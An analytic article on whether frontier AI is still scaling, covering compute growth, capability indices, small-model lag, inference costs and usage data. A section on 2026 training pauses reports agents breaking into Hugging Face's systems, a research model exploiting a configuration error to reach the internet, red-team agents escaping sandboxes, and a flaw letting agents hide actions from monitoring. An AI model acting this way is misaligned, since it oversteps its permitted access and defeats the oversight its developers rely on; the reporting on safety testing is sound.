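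If OpenAI's share was still about a tenth in 2025, final training runs took up only about 5% of its total compute spending. The company could therefore double its largest run without new chips by moving another 5% from experiments or users. It could also quadruple its number of chips while training its flagship model with less compute than the last one, as seems to have happened with GPT-5. OpenAI's R&D spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller.

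Growing computing capacity is good evidence that developers can train larger models and that they still expect computing power to be worth buying, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of any particular training run.

### How long can fivefold growth last?

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Of these, the length of runs will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier runs will last about nine months by around 2027, and longer ones would make little economic sense.

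The reason is that chips and training methods keep improving. A developer that starts a long run today is committed to today's methods, while a competitor can wait, start with better ones and finish on the same day with a better model. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a run lasting T years uses what was available when it began. For a model due on a fixed date, the useful compute is then proportional to:

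T × e^(−g × T)

The first factor is the benefit of running for longer, and the second is the disadvantage of starting with older technology. Their product is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year training methods become 3 times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. Multiplying these gives a combined improvement of about 4.05 times a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length for a training run is therefore 1/1.4 years, or about 8.6 months.

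The estimate has wide margins. It puts the longest sensible training run at 6 to 14 months, and the date when the trend reaches that length between August 2025 and September 2029. Developers may also be able to add new chips during a run, which weakens part of the argument. If run lengths did stop growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

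That depends on how many chips they can get. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This was a slowdown in growth from an exceptional year, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's success. Sales are still rising fast, but other quantities have been rising faster:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
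|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | Since 2020 | 5 times |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 2023 to 2025 | 4 times |
| AI computing capacity worldwide | 2025 | 3 times |
| New AI computing capacity sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times |

Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of AI computing power only if each run uses a larger share of its developer's computing power or the developer holds a larger share of the world's. Both shares can still rise. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 3% of what the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year, assuming 35% utilisation and Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents.

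This room for growth could disappear within a few years, though. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's capacity triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production. Continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI considers that unsustainable unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth, although it also writes on its dashboard that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

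Such a slowdown would come from a shortage of chips or money, and it could happen even if scaling still worked as well as before.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 for what they said were safety and security reasons. The first pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

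OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

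By the end of November, OpenAI was training and releasing models again. It had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety criteria, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

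Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. The delay is still in force, and it affects frontier scaling more directly than a delayed release would because pretraining still uses a large part of a new model's compute.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists other possible motives. The companies might want to keep competitors out, cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or hide a shortage of computing capacity. They might also be afraid of what they are building. Companies rarely have only one motive, and outsiders can't rule out the financial ones. But METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, did find several security weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have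 used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A company short of money would also have had little reason to resume training after 11 days.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI also describe models that are still improving. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. Exame's account of the same reporting says that unreleased models outperform every released one in mathematics, science and AI research. Employees may overrate their own company's work, and nobody outside can test these models. Still, their worry about rapid progress is the opposite of what we would expect if progress had stagnated. Some employees are discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, though neither company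 has announced a general halt.

The pauses so far are too short to change the long-term trend much. With compute growing fivefold a year, an 11-day delay leaves a developer's training compute about 5% below where it would otherwise have been, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate for a closed model. A two-month delay would leave it about 24% below. Longer or repeated delays would be clear in the data, but only after analysts had estimates for the models of 2026 and 2027.

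## Is the frontier still advancing, and are small models catching up with it?

Training compute doesn't measure a model's capability. Direct measures of capability suggest that frontier models have improved faster since 2024 than before. Small models have improved quickly too, but the best of them seem to have been further behind the frontier in April 2026 than in mid-2024.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

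Models eventually get nearly full marks on any benchmark, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by putting scores from many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from all the scores. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models share benchmarks with both. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

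Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the highest score rose by 6 points a year.

Pauses of a few months between record scores are ordinary. OpenAI's o1 kept the top score for more than three months after December 2024. When Epoch AI collected the data on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had led for almost three months with 162.5 points, while the trend line had risen to about 165. That could have looked like a plateau, but two days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167, according to Epoch AI's page on the model.

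In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by comparing a single straight line with two connected lines, using models released from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit had a bend in April 2024, where the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The new rate is plausibly 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one, so even the low end of the range is an acceleration. The date of the change is uncertain because only 17 models set a new record in those four years and the analysis did not test a curve that steepens gradually.

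A point on the index has no fixed practical meaning, and Epoch AI concedes that the general capability behind the scores is hard to interpret. Estimated scores also change as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data to 161.7 in the September data, a difference equal to about two months of frontier progress.

A more basic objection is that benchmark scores may not reflect usefulness. The newsletter Interconnects says people trust them less than they used to as a guide to real-world performance. Its example is Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent scores but hardly featured in the agents people were testing and using. If developers have become better at preparing models for tests, part of the gain of 14 points a year doesn't reflect more useful models. That part would have to be growing to explain the acceleration, and nobody has measured its size.

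### Tests near their limits

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating each model's success to how long the people took. In figures compiled by Epoch AI, the horizon rises from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 19 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.3 hours for GPT-5 and 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

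METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could already have been anywhere from 1.8 to 20 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's results show rapid progress up to early 2026 but can't show whether it has continued at the same pace since.

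ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar environments that resemble simple video games and doesn't explain the rules. People can solve all of the environments, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% at release. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9% on the same day. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. Even by that score, the test went from almost impossible in March to more than half solved six months later.

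### Better scores without larger training runs

The two ARC-AGI-3 results also show that a score can rise by 37 points without further training. Rising capability is therefore weak evidence that developers are still scaling up training.

For example, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on the index in Epoch AI's September table. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released a month later, scores 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training raised total training compute by only about 18%. The frontier normally takes almost six months to rise by 6.6 points.

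GPT-5 used roughly an eighth of the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, but scored about 3 points higher. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is uncertain, but even its upper end is less than half of Grok 4's. GPT-5 also scored 24 points higher than the original GPT-4 with only about three times the compute. The rest of the improvement came from changes such as better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

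This is why the acceleration of 2024 doesn't show that training runs were growing faster. Epoch AI says that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't match exactly, since the date range for the change in slope ends in August 2024 and OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. However, the method requires the two fitted lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September could appear as an earlier change in slope.

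The evidence weakens the stagnation argument's first claim, that each new frontier model improves on the last by less than before. It doesn't show how long developers could keep up this pace without larger training runs, because the savings from post-training were probably temporary.

### How many months behind?

Most studies of whether small models are catching up measure the lag, which is the number of months between a frontier model reaching a score and a small or open model matching it. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for models that run on one gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. That is enough memory for a model with about 40 billion parameters quantised to four bits. Epoch AI fitted one line to the scores of the best frontier models and another to those of the best models that run on the card, then measured the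 average gap between the lines in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The longest lag was on LM Arena, a site where people ask their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers can prepare a model for a fixed benchmark more easily than for visitors' questions. The result therefore fits Epoch AI's caution that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, and that the real lag may be somewhat longer as a result. But LM Arena voters may reward a pleasant style over a correct answer.

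The lag looks similar or slightly longer in more recent data. In Epoch AI's September table, the best model that would fit on the same card is Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which was released in April 2026 and scores 145.0 points. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass that score, in April 2025, 12 months earlier.

Tunguz estimates that models small enough for a laptop match frontier models after only three or four months, while phone-sized models take 23 months. The phone figure is the time between the releases of GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model that matches it. His comparison uses HumanEval, an old set of short programming exercises, so it is weak evidence about factual knowledge or long tasks.

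Shorter estimates of the lag behind the frontier often refer to open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI put their lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up, which counts an open model as level with an older frontier model unless the older model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the best estimate of the open model's capability has to be higher than the older model's, the lag is six months.

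Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true difference may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, and companies with closed models sometimes keep their best ones unreleased. *How far behind are open models?* describes a possible bias in the other direction. The first model to pass a given score has often been lucky, and benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models could look further ahead than they are.

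Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by recent open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they argue that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly, whereas hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. This is good evidence that a company can now get strong models without a closed supplier. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as the gaming card can hold, so its success doesn't show that small models are catching up.

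Some tests make small models look level with the frontier because the tasks are too easy to separate them. In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) gave models a small coding task to complete as agents. The laptop models of late 2025 never succeeded, but two released in early 2026 succeeded 90% of the time. The three models that represented the frontier scored between 80% and 100%. They included GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 17 points ahead of it on the ECI. A test that gives such different models similar scores can show that laptop models have become useful, but not how close they are to the frontier.

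### Why the gap in scores matters more

A short lag can hide a large difference in ability, because it measures the time since an earlier model reached the same score rather than the gap to the best current model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a score GPT-5.4 reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

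If the frontier rises steadily, the two are related by a simple formula:

score gap = frontier's yearly rise × lag in years

At 14 points a year, a lag of 8 months means a score gap of about 9 points. If the frontier stopped and small models kept gaining 14 points a year, the gap would start to shrink immediately, falling to under 5 points after four months and to zero after eight. The lag would stay at 8 months until small models caught up, because they would still be reaching scores that the frontier had reached 8 months before.

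If small models are improving and their gap with the frontier isn't shrinking, the frontier must be improving too. This isn't independent evidence of frontier progress, because calculating the gap already requires a score for the best frontier model. But it shows why progress in small models isn't by itself a sign of stagnation. Small models can improve rapidly whether the frontier has stopped or is moving just as fast, and we can tell which is happening only by measuring the gap.

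Epoch AI's table lets us calculate the gap for models with up to 40 billion parameters. The lag in the last column is the time since a frontier model first reached the small model's score.

| Date | Best frontier model | Best small model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 126 | LLaMA-33B, 107 | 19 | Not available |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 | Gemma 2 27B, 122 | 8 | 15 months |
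| December 2024 | o1, 143 | Phi-4, 131 | 12 | 3 months |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 150 | gpt-oss-20b, 137 | 13 | 8 months |
| Mid-April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 159 | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, 145 | 14 | 12 months |
| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 162 | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, 145 | 17 | 12 months |

Small models were catching up with the frontier between March 2023 and June 2024. The frontier gained only 4 points while the best small model gained more than 15, so the gap fell from 19 points to 8, as we would expect if the frontier had nearly stopped. Over the next 22 months, the small models gained another 23 points, but the frontier gained 32, so the gap grew again.

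Someone tracking the lag instead would have thought small models were catching up. The lag fell from 15 months in June 2024 to 3 months in December, when Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, beat a score that the frontier had first passed in September. Five days after Phi-4's release, o1 put the frontier 12 points ahead.

These gaps are approximate. The scores are uncertain enough that the gap may have stayed about the same since mid-2024, although it is very unlikely to have closed. Epoch AI's benchmark collection also prioritizes models near the frontier and underrepresents small ones. For example, it has no score for Qwen3.6 27B, which leads the models of its size in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* with 46 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 39 points on that index and 142 in Epoch AI's table, so including Qwen might reduce the gap by a few points.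 If small models are tuned more heavily to benchmarks than frontier models, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

There is also some evidence that small models are closing the gap. Epoch AI found that the LM Arena ratings of models that fit on a gaming graphics card rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. But much of the difference comes from early in the period. The best small model was 130 points behind GPT-4 in August 2023, 57 points behind GPT-4o in June 2024, and 79 points behind GPT-5 in August 2025.

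The gap between the frontier and open-weight models of any size changes quickly. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it scored 157.3 on the ECI, only 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, but the release of GPT-6 Astra in September widened the gap to about 10 points. A measurement from a single month can make open models appear to be catching up or falling behind, depending on whether a new open or closed model has just come out.

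If the frontier stopped advancing, a large gap could remain for some time. Small models gained about 12.5 points a year between June 2024 and April 2026. At that rate, they would need about 16 months to close a 17-point gap, and longer if their progress slowed because their teacher models had stopped improving. A gap that kept shrinking over several releases would suggest that the frontier had stalled.

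### What a given score costs

Falling prices are often part of the case that small models are catching up. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance was falling. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens, then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + b₂ × t

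Here s is the model's score as a fraction and t is the date. The coefficient b₂ measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score. For the models that offered the best value when they appeared, cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. GPQA Diamond provided the best data, with 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, had only 19 models, and its result is too uncertain to show that cost fell.

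Better chips, better algorithms and smaller profit margins all lower the cost. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, since any company can offer them and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms reduce costs about threefold a year. This is consistent with the Densing Law, which describes rising ability per parameter.

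Token prices alone can exaggerate how much the cost of using AI has fallen. Epoch AI's records show that a model matching GPT-4 Turbo's MMLU score cost $15 per million tokens in November 2023 and $0.18 in February 2025, an 83-fold fall in 15 months. But a reasoning model with a low price per token may still be expensive to use because it writes many tokens for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the cost of the whole test.

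According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, a 2026 Epoch AI report found that the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question, using a model that gets at least 81.25% of them right, had fallen 13-fold a year. Across five benchmarks, the cost of a given level of performance fell by 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year), but by only 32% a quarter two years later (about 5-fold a year).

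Tom's Hardware suggests that costs may be falling more slowly because AI progress is slowing, or because savings are harder to find now that chips and energy cost more. A third possibility is that the cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. If this explains the slower fall, it is normal for an aging product and has little to do with the frontier.

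The report also found some evidence of benchmark tuning. Epoch AI randomised parts of some tests, which makes training on the questions less useful, and costs fell faster on the other tests. Some of the apparent saving probably comes from cheap models that have learned the test better than the underlying skill.

A cheap model isn't necessarily small. OpenAI says its low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna performs about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier for roughly 6% of the cost per task. Luna scores 156.2 on the ECI, 11 points more than Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, but OpenAI has not published Luna's size.

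The cost of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling, but the cost of running benchmarks on new models has stayed level or risen. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning, and report that running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars. If models had stopped improving, efficiency gains should have made these tests cheaper. Instead, developers have used the savings to reach higher scores.

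This supports the view that the frontier is still moving, but sceptics have a reasonable complaint. Gundlach and colleagues argue that when a model scores higher only by using far more computation, the practical advance is smaller than the score suggests. Customers satisfied with last year's performance pay much less each year, while those who want the best available may pay as much as before or more.

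## What do figures on model use count, and what do they miss?

If last year's performance is good enough for many customers, some of their work should be moving to smaller and cheaper models. Usage figures from 2025 and 2026 show some of this shift, but its size, and sometimes its direction, depends on what the figures count.

### One market in several units

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from those applications to AI models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers used at least one open-weight model in production in June 2026. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens that month but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Open-weight use can therefore look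 small or large depending on whether one counts customers, tokens or spending. The token and spending shares also imply that an open-weight token cost, on average, about a tenth as much as a token from other models.

Each common unit has its own blind spots:

- A count of devices includes every phone or computer that has a model on it, even if the owner never uses it.
- Downloads are copies of a model. One copy may serve millions of customers, while a developer's test software may fetch the same model a hundred times and serve nobody.
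- A count of queries gives a question about the weather the same weight as an instruction to rewrite a program.
- Tokens reflect the length of the work, but a token from a tiny model counts as much as one from the largest.
- Spending reflects what buyers will pay, and leaves out free use and models that people run on their own machines.
- Inference compute is the best guide to how many chips the work needs, but companies rarely publish it.

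A hypothetical market shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 100 million people each use one of three models: a phone model with 3 billion active parameters, a cheap cloud model with 20 billion, or a frontier model with 100 billion. Phone users send two queries a day of 500 tokens each. Users of the cheap cloud model and the frontier model send eight queries a day. These average 5,000 tokens on the cheap model, at $0.50 per million tokens, and 10,000 on the frontier model, at $5 per million. As before, each token takes two operations per active parameter.

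| Share of | Phone model | Cheap cloud model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Queries | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Tokens | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| Spending | 0% | 13% | 87% |
| Inference compute | under 1% | 23% | 77% |

A phone maker, a request-routing company and a chip seller could each publish an accurate chart of this market, and each chart would show a different leader.

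### What OpenRouter can see

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest public studies of AI use, measures use in tokens. It analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to over 300 models. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz conducted the study jointly. The researchers knew which model handled each request and how long the request was, but they had no access to the text. Their comparisons of models mostly cover November 2024 to November 2025.

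By the end of that period, open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. The researchers divided these models into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). Small models' share of open-weight tokens fell over the year, even though developers kept releasing new ones, while medium and large models gained. The medium class hardly existed on OpenRouter until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. The researchers suggest that small models may no longer dominate open-weight use, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the stagnation argument were right.

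The three size classes cover only open-weight models, which make up a third of the market, so they leave out small closed models, no matter how popular those are.

Measuring use in tokens may also have contributed to the decline in small models' share. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. Coding requests often contain over 20,000 input tokens, compared with an average of about 6,000 for all requests. Small models could therefore have lost token share even while receiving more requests.

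The researchers also point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and OpenRouter cannot count that use. They accept that total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, made this the main point of its reply. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* notes that programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio let people run models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on ordinary computers. Mozilla.ai considers it highly probable that small models are widely used for tasks such as translation, summarisation and processing local data.

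Mozilla.ai is right that the OpenRouter study misses local use, but its reply doesn't count that use either, and it promotes the company's own software for tracking it. The study is good evidence about developers who pay for access to hosted models. They have less reason than other people to choose a model small enough to run at home, so their preferences are weak evidence of everybody else's.

OpenRouter has grown a lot since the study. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts its 2026 traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, which means it now matches the study's headline token count in less than two weeks. Its revenue per token has fallen by about 60%. Since OpenRouter charges around 5% on top of each model's price, the average token must have become much cheaper. Sacra attributes this to developers sending easy and moderately difficult work to cheap open-weight models,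 especially Chinese ones.

In a column carried by Hindustan Times, Andy Kessler cites OpenRouter in saying that American developers' market share fell from 70% to 30% in a year. He does not say what the share measures, but it is probably tokens, because closed models from outside China averaged 70% of tokens in the OpenRouter study. He adds that all the companies are still growing.

### Frontier, standard and open-weight

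Data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles bill payments, show almost the reverse. Ramp tracks AI spending by more than 85,000 American businesses, and its dashboard lists Anthropic with 59.8% of token volume, OpenAI with 37.2% and DeepSeek with 0.2%. The listed shares add up to 100%, so they probably leave out tokens that businesses buy through services like OpenRouter. Ramp's figures mostly cover companies that buy directly from a model developer, whereas OpenRouter attracts software developers who want to compare models and switch between them.

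In September 2026, Ramp's data became the main evidence that businesses were turning away from frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that these models' share of usage had dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Big Technology, a newsletter, described the same figures as shares of "AI dollars", but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the source of the figures, gives them as shares of tokens. It adds that 53% was a peak and that 45% was still above the share at the start of July, so whether the share rose or fell by September depends on the starting date.

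The frontier share is much higher when measured in dollars. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) puts it at 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. The two measures are compatible because frontier tokens are more expensive. If 45% of the tokens brought in about 68% of the money, the average frontier token cost roughly two and a half times as much as the average token from a cheaper model. This estimate is rough because the token and spending shares come from different months.

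Ramp's broad definition of AI spending includes subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented chips (TechInformed, 2026). Among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a few similar companies can move the total.

The August figures show how easily this can mislead. Ramp first reported that monthly AI spending per employee in the top 1% had fallen by 9.7%, and its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said engineers' summer holidays might be part of the reason. He later ruled that out because token use had risen over the same period. By October, spending in this group had reached $10,200 per employee, above the July high of $9,873 in Ramp's revised data.

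Ramp compares frontier models with cheaper ones it calls "standard", giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series as examples. These standard models run in data centres and are not necessarily small. Some businesses told Ramp that they now make a standard model the default for all employees because it performs well and costs less. This suggests that many buyers find the second-best model good enough, but it doesn't show that they are switching to models that could run on a laptop.

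The same is true of open-weight models. Parmy Olson (Bloomberg Opinion, 2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, which studies corporate technology buying. In the survey, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of enterprise token use, up from 23% a year earlier, and respondents expected the share to reach 41% within twelve months. Respondents may not know exactly how many tokens their companies use, and the column does not explain how the firm weighted large and small companies.

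Ramp finds much narrower adoption. Only 6.4% of its businesses that pay for AI use platforms offering many developers' models, which Ramp treats as a proxy for open-weight use. The true figure is probably lower, since these platforms also sell closed models. Both results could be right, because Ramp counts businesses while the survey counts tokens, and a few heavy users can account for a large share of tokens. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that businesses on these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 across all businesses that paid for AI. Ramp's measure leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own chips.

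Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian thinks they are adding cheap models rather than replacing the ones they already buy. The growth in their spending supports this view, but the 96.4% figure adds little, because a company that had moved half its work away from Anthropic would still be paying Anthropic.

Many of the open-weight models gaining ground are very large. Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) gives as an example of what interests businesses, has more than a trillion parameters, as does DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In June, DeepSeek's models processed 22.6% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, more than three quarters of the open-weight total. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens reached 62% on 22 August. These figures are strong evidence that users are moving to cheaper suppliers, but not that they are moving to smaller models.

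Some changes don't appear in any of these categories. According to Olson, Microsoft and Meta have reduced their internal use of Claude in favour of their own proprietary systems. Anthropic loses tokens and revenue as a result, but no open-weight model gains any, and no other developer records a sale.

### A smaller share of a larger market

Spending on frontier models can grow even as their share of total AI spending falls. If total spending doubles from $100 million to $200 million in a year while the frontier share falls from 53% to 45%, frontier spending still rises from $53 million to $90 million, or about 70%. With the same drop in share, frontier spending would fall only if total spending grew by less than about 18%.

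Ramp's 53% and 45% are shares of tokens, though, so prices matter too:

frontier revenue = total tokens × frontier share × price per frontier token

If total tokens doubled and the frontier share fell from 53% to 45%, frontier models would process 70% more tokens. If their price also fell by 41%, as the average price in Ramp's data did between March and September 2026, revenue from frontier models would be almost unchanged (1.70 × 0.59 ≈ 1). But the average price falls partly because customers switch to cheaper models, so the price of frontier tokens has probably fallen by less than 41%.

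On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models rose from 11% to 29% of tokens between April and June 2026, but spending on closed models also grew. Total spending on the gateway rose by 27% in June, and open-weight models received less than 4% of that month's total. Even if they had received nothing in May, spending on closed models must have grown by more than a fifth in June. Some of that growth may have come from new customers who had previously bought the same models elsewhere.

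Among businesses using Ramp, the number of tokens is growing much faster than spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that token spending barely grew in August and September, although token volume rose. In October, businesses spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% more on Anthropic's, while the average price per token fell by about 21% in a month. If these figures cover roughly the same period, the number of tokens must have grown by more than a quarter, so demand in the same month could be described as booming or flat depending on whether it is measured in tokens or spending.

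The share of use counted as "frontier" can also change with the definition, even when nobody has changed what they use. In his analysis of OpenRouter's data, Tunguz counts only the model with the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index each week as state of the art. Under that rule, a popular model's use stops counting as frontier as soon as a higher-scoring model comes out. Ramp's list includes several models at once, and grew to include GPT-6 Astra, so its share is less sensitive to any one release.

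### Can local models answer 88.7% of queries?

Kessler also argues that models running on personal computers will take over much of the work of data centres. As evidence that these models are almost as capable as those in data centres, he quotes Stanford researchers' finding that a local model "can successfully answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries". The figure comes from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 20 local models on about a million queries. Half were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, and a few tens of thousands came from two difficult exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

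The 88.7% figure includes every query that at least one of the models answered successfully, which assumes a perfect way of choosing the right model for each query. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3%.

Taking the best of 20 answers can make weak models look strong. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question. If 20 models guessed at random, the chance that at least one would be right is:

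1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so this is not an estimate of the study's error. But it shows why the group's score doesn't measure the ability of any single model that somebody might install. On SuperGPQA, the local models together scored at least 77%, while the best of them scored 51.5% alone. The researchers acknowledge this effect. Their frontier score on the same exam, 66.5%, matches the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so the frontier models seem not to have had the same advantage.

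The 88.7% figure is also hard to reproduce from the paper's other results. It is close to the plain average of the scores on the four sets of questions, but weighting every query equally would give about 93%. The share of reasoning questions that at least one local model answered correctly is 63.0% in another table and 88.3% elsewhere in the paper. The study's simulation of a service that combines local and cloud models uses 80.7% as the share of queries that the local models can handle.

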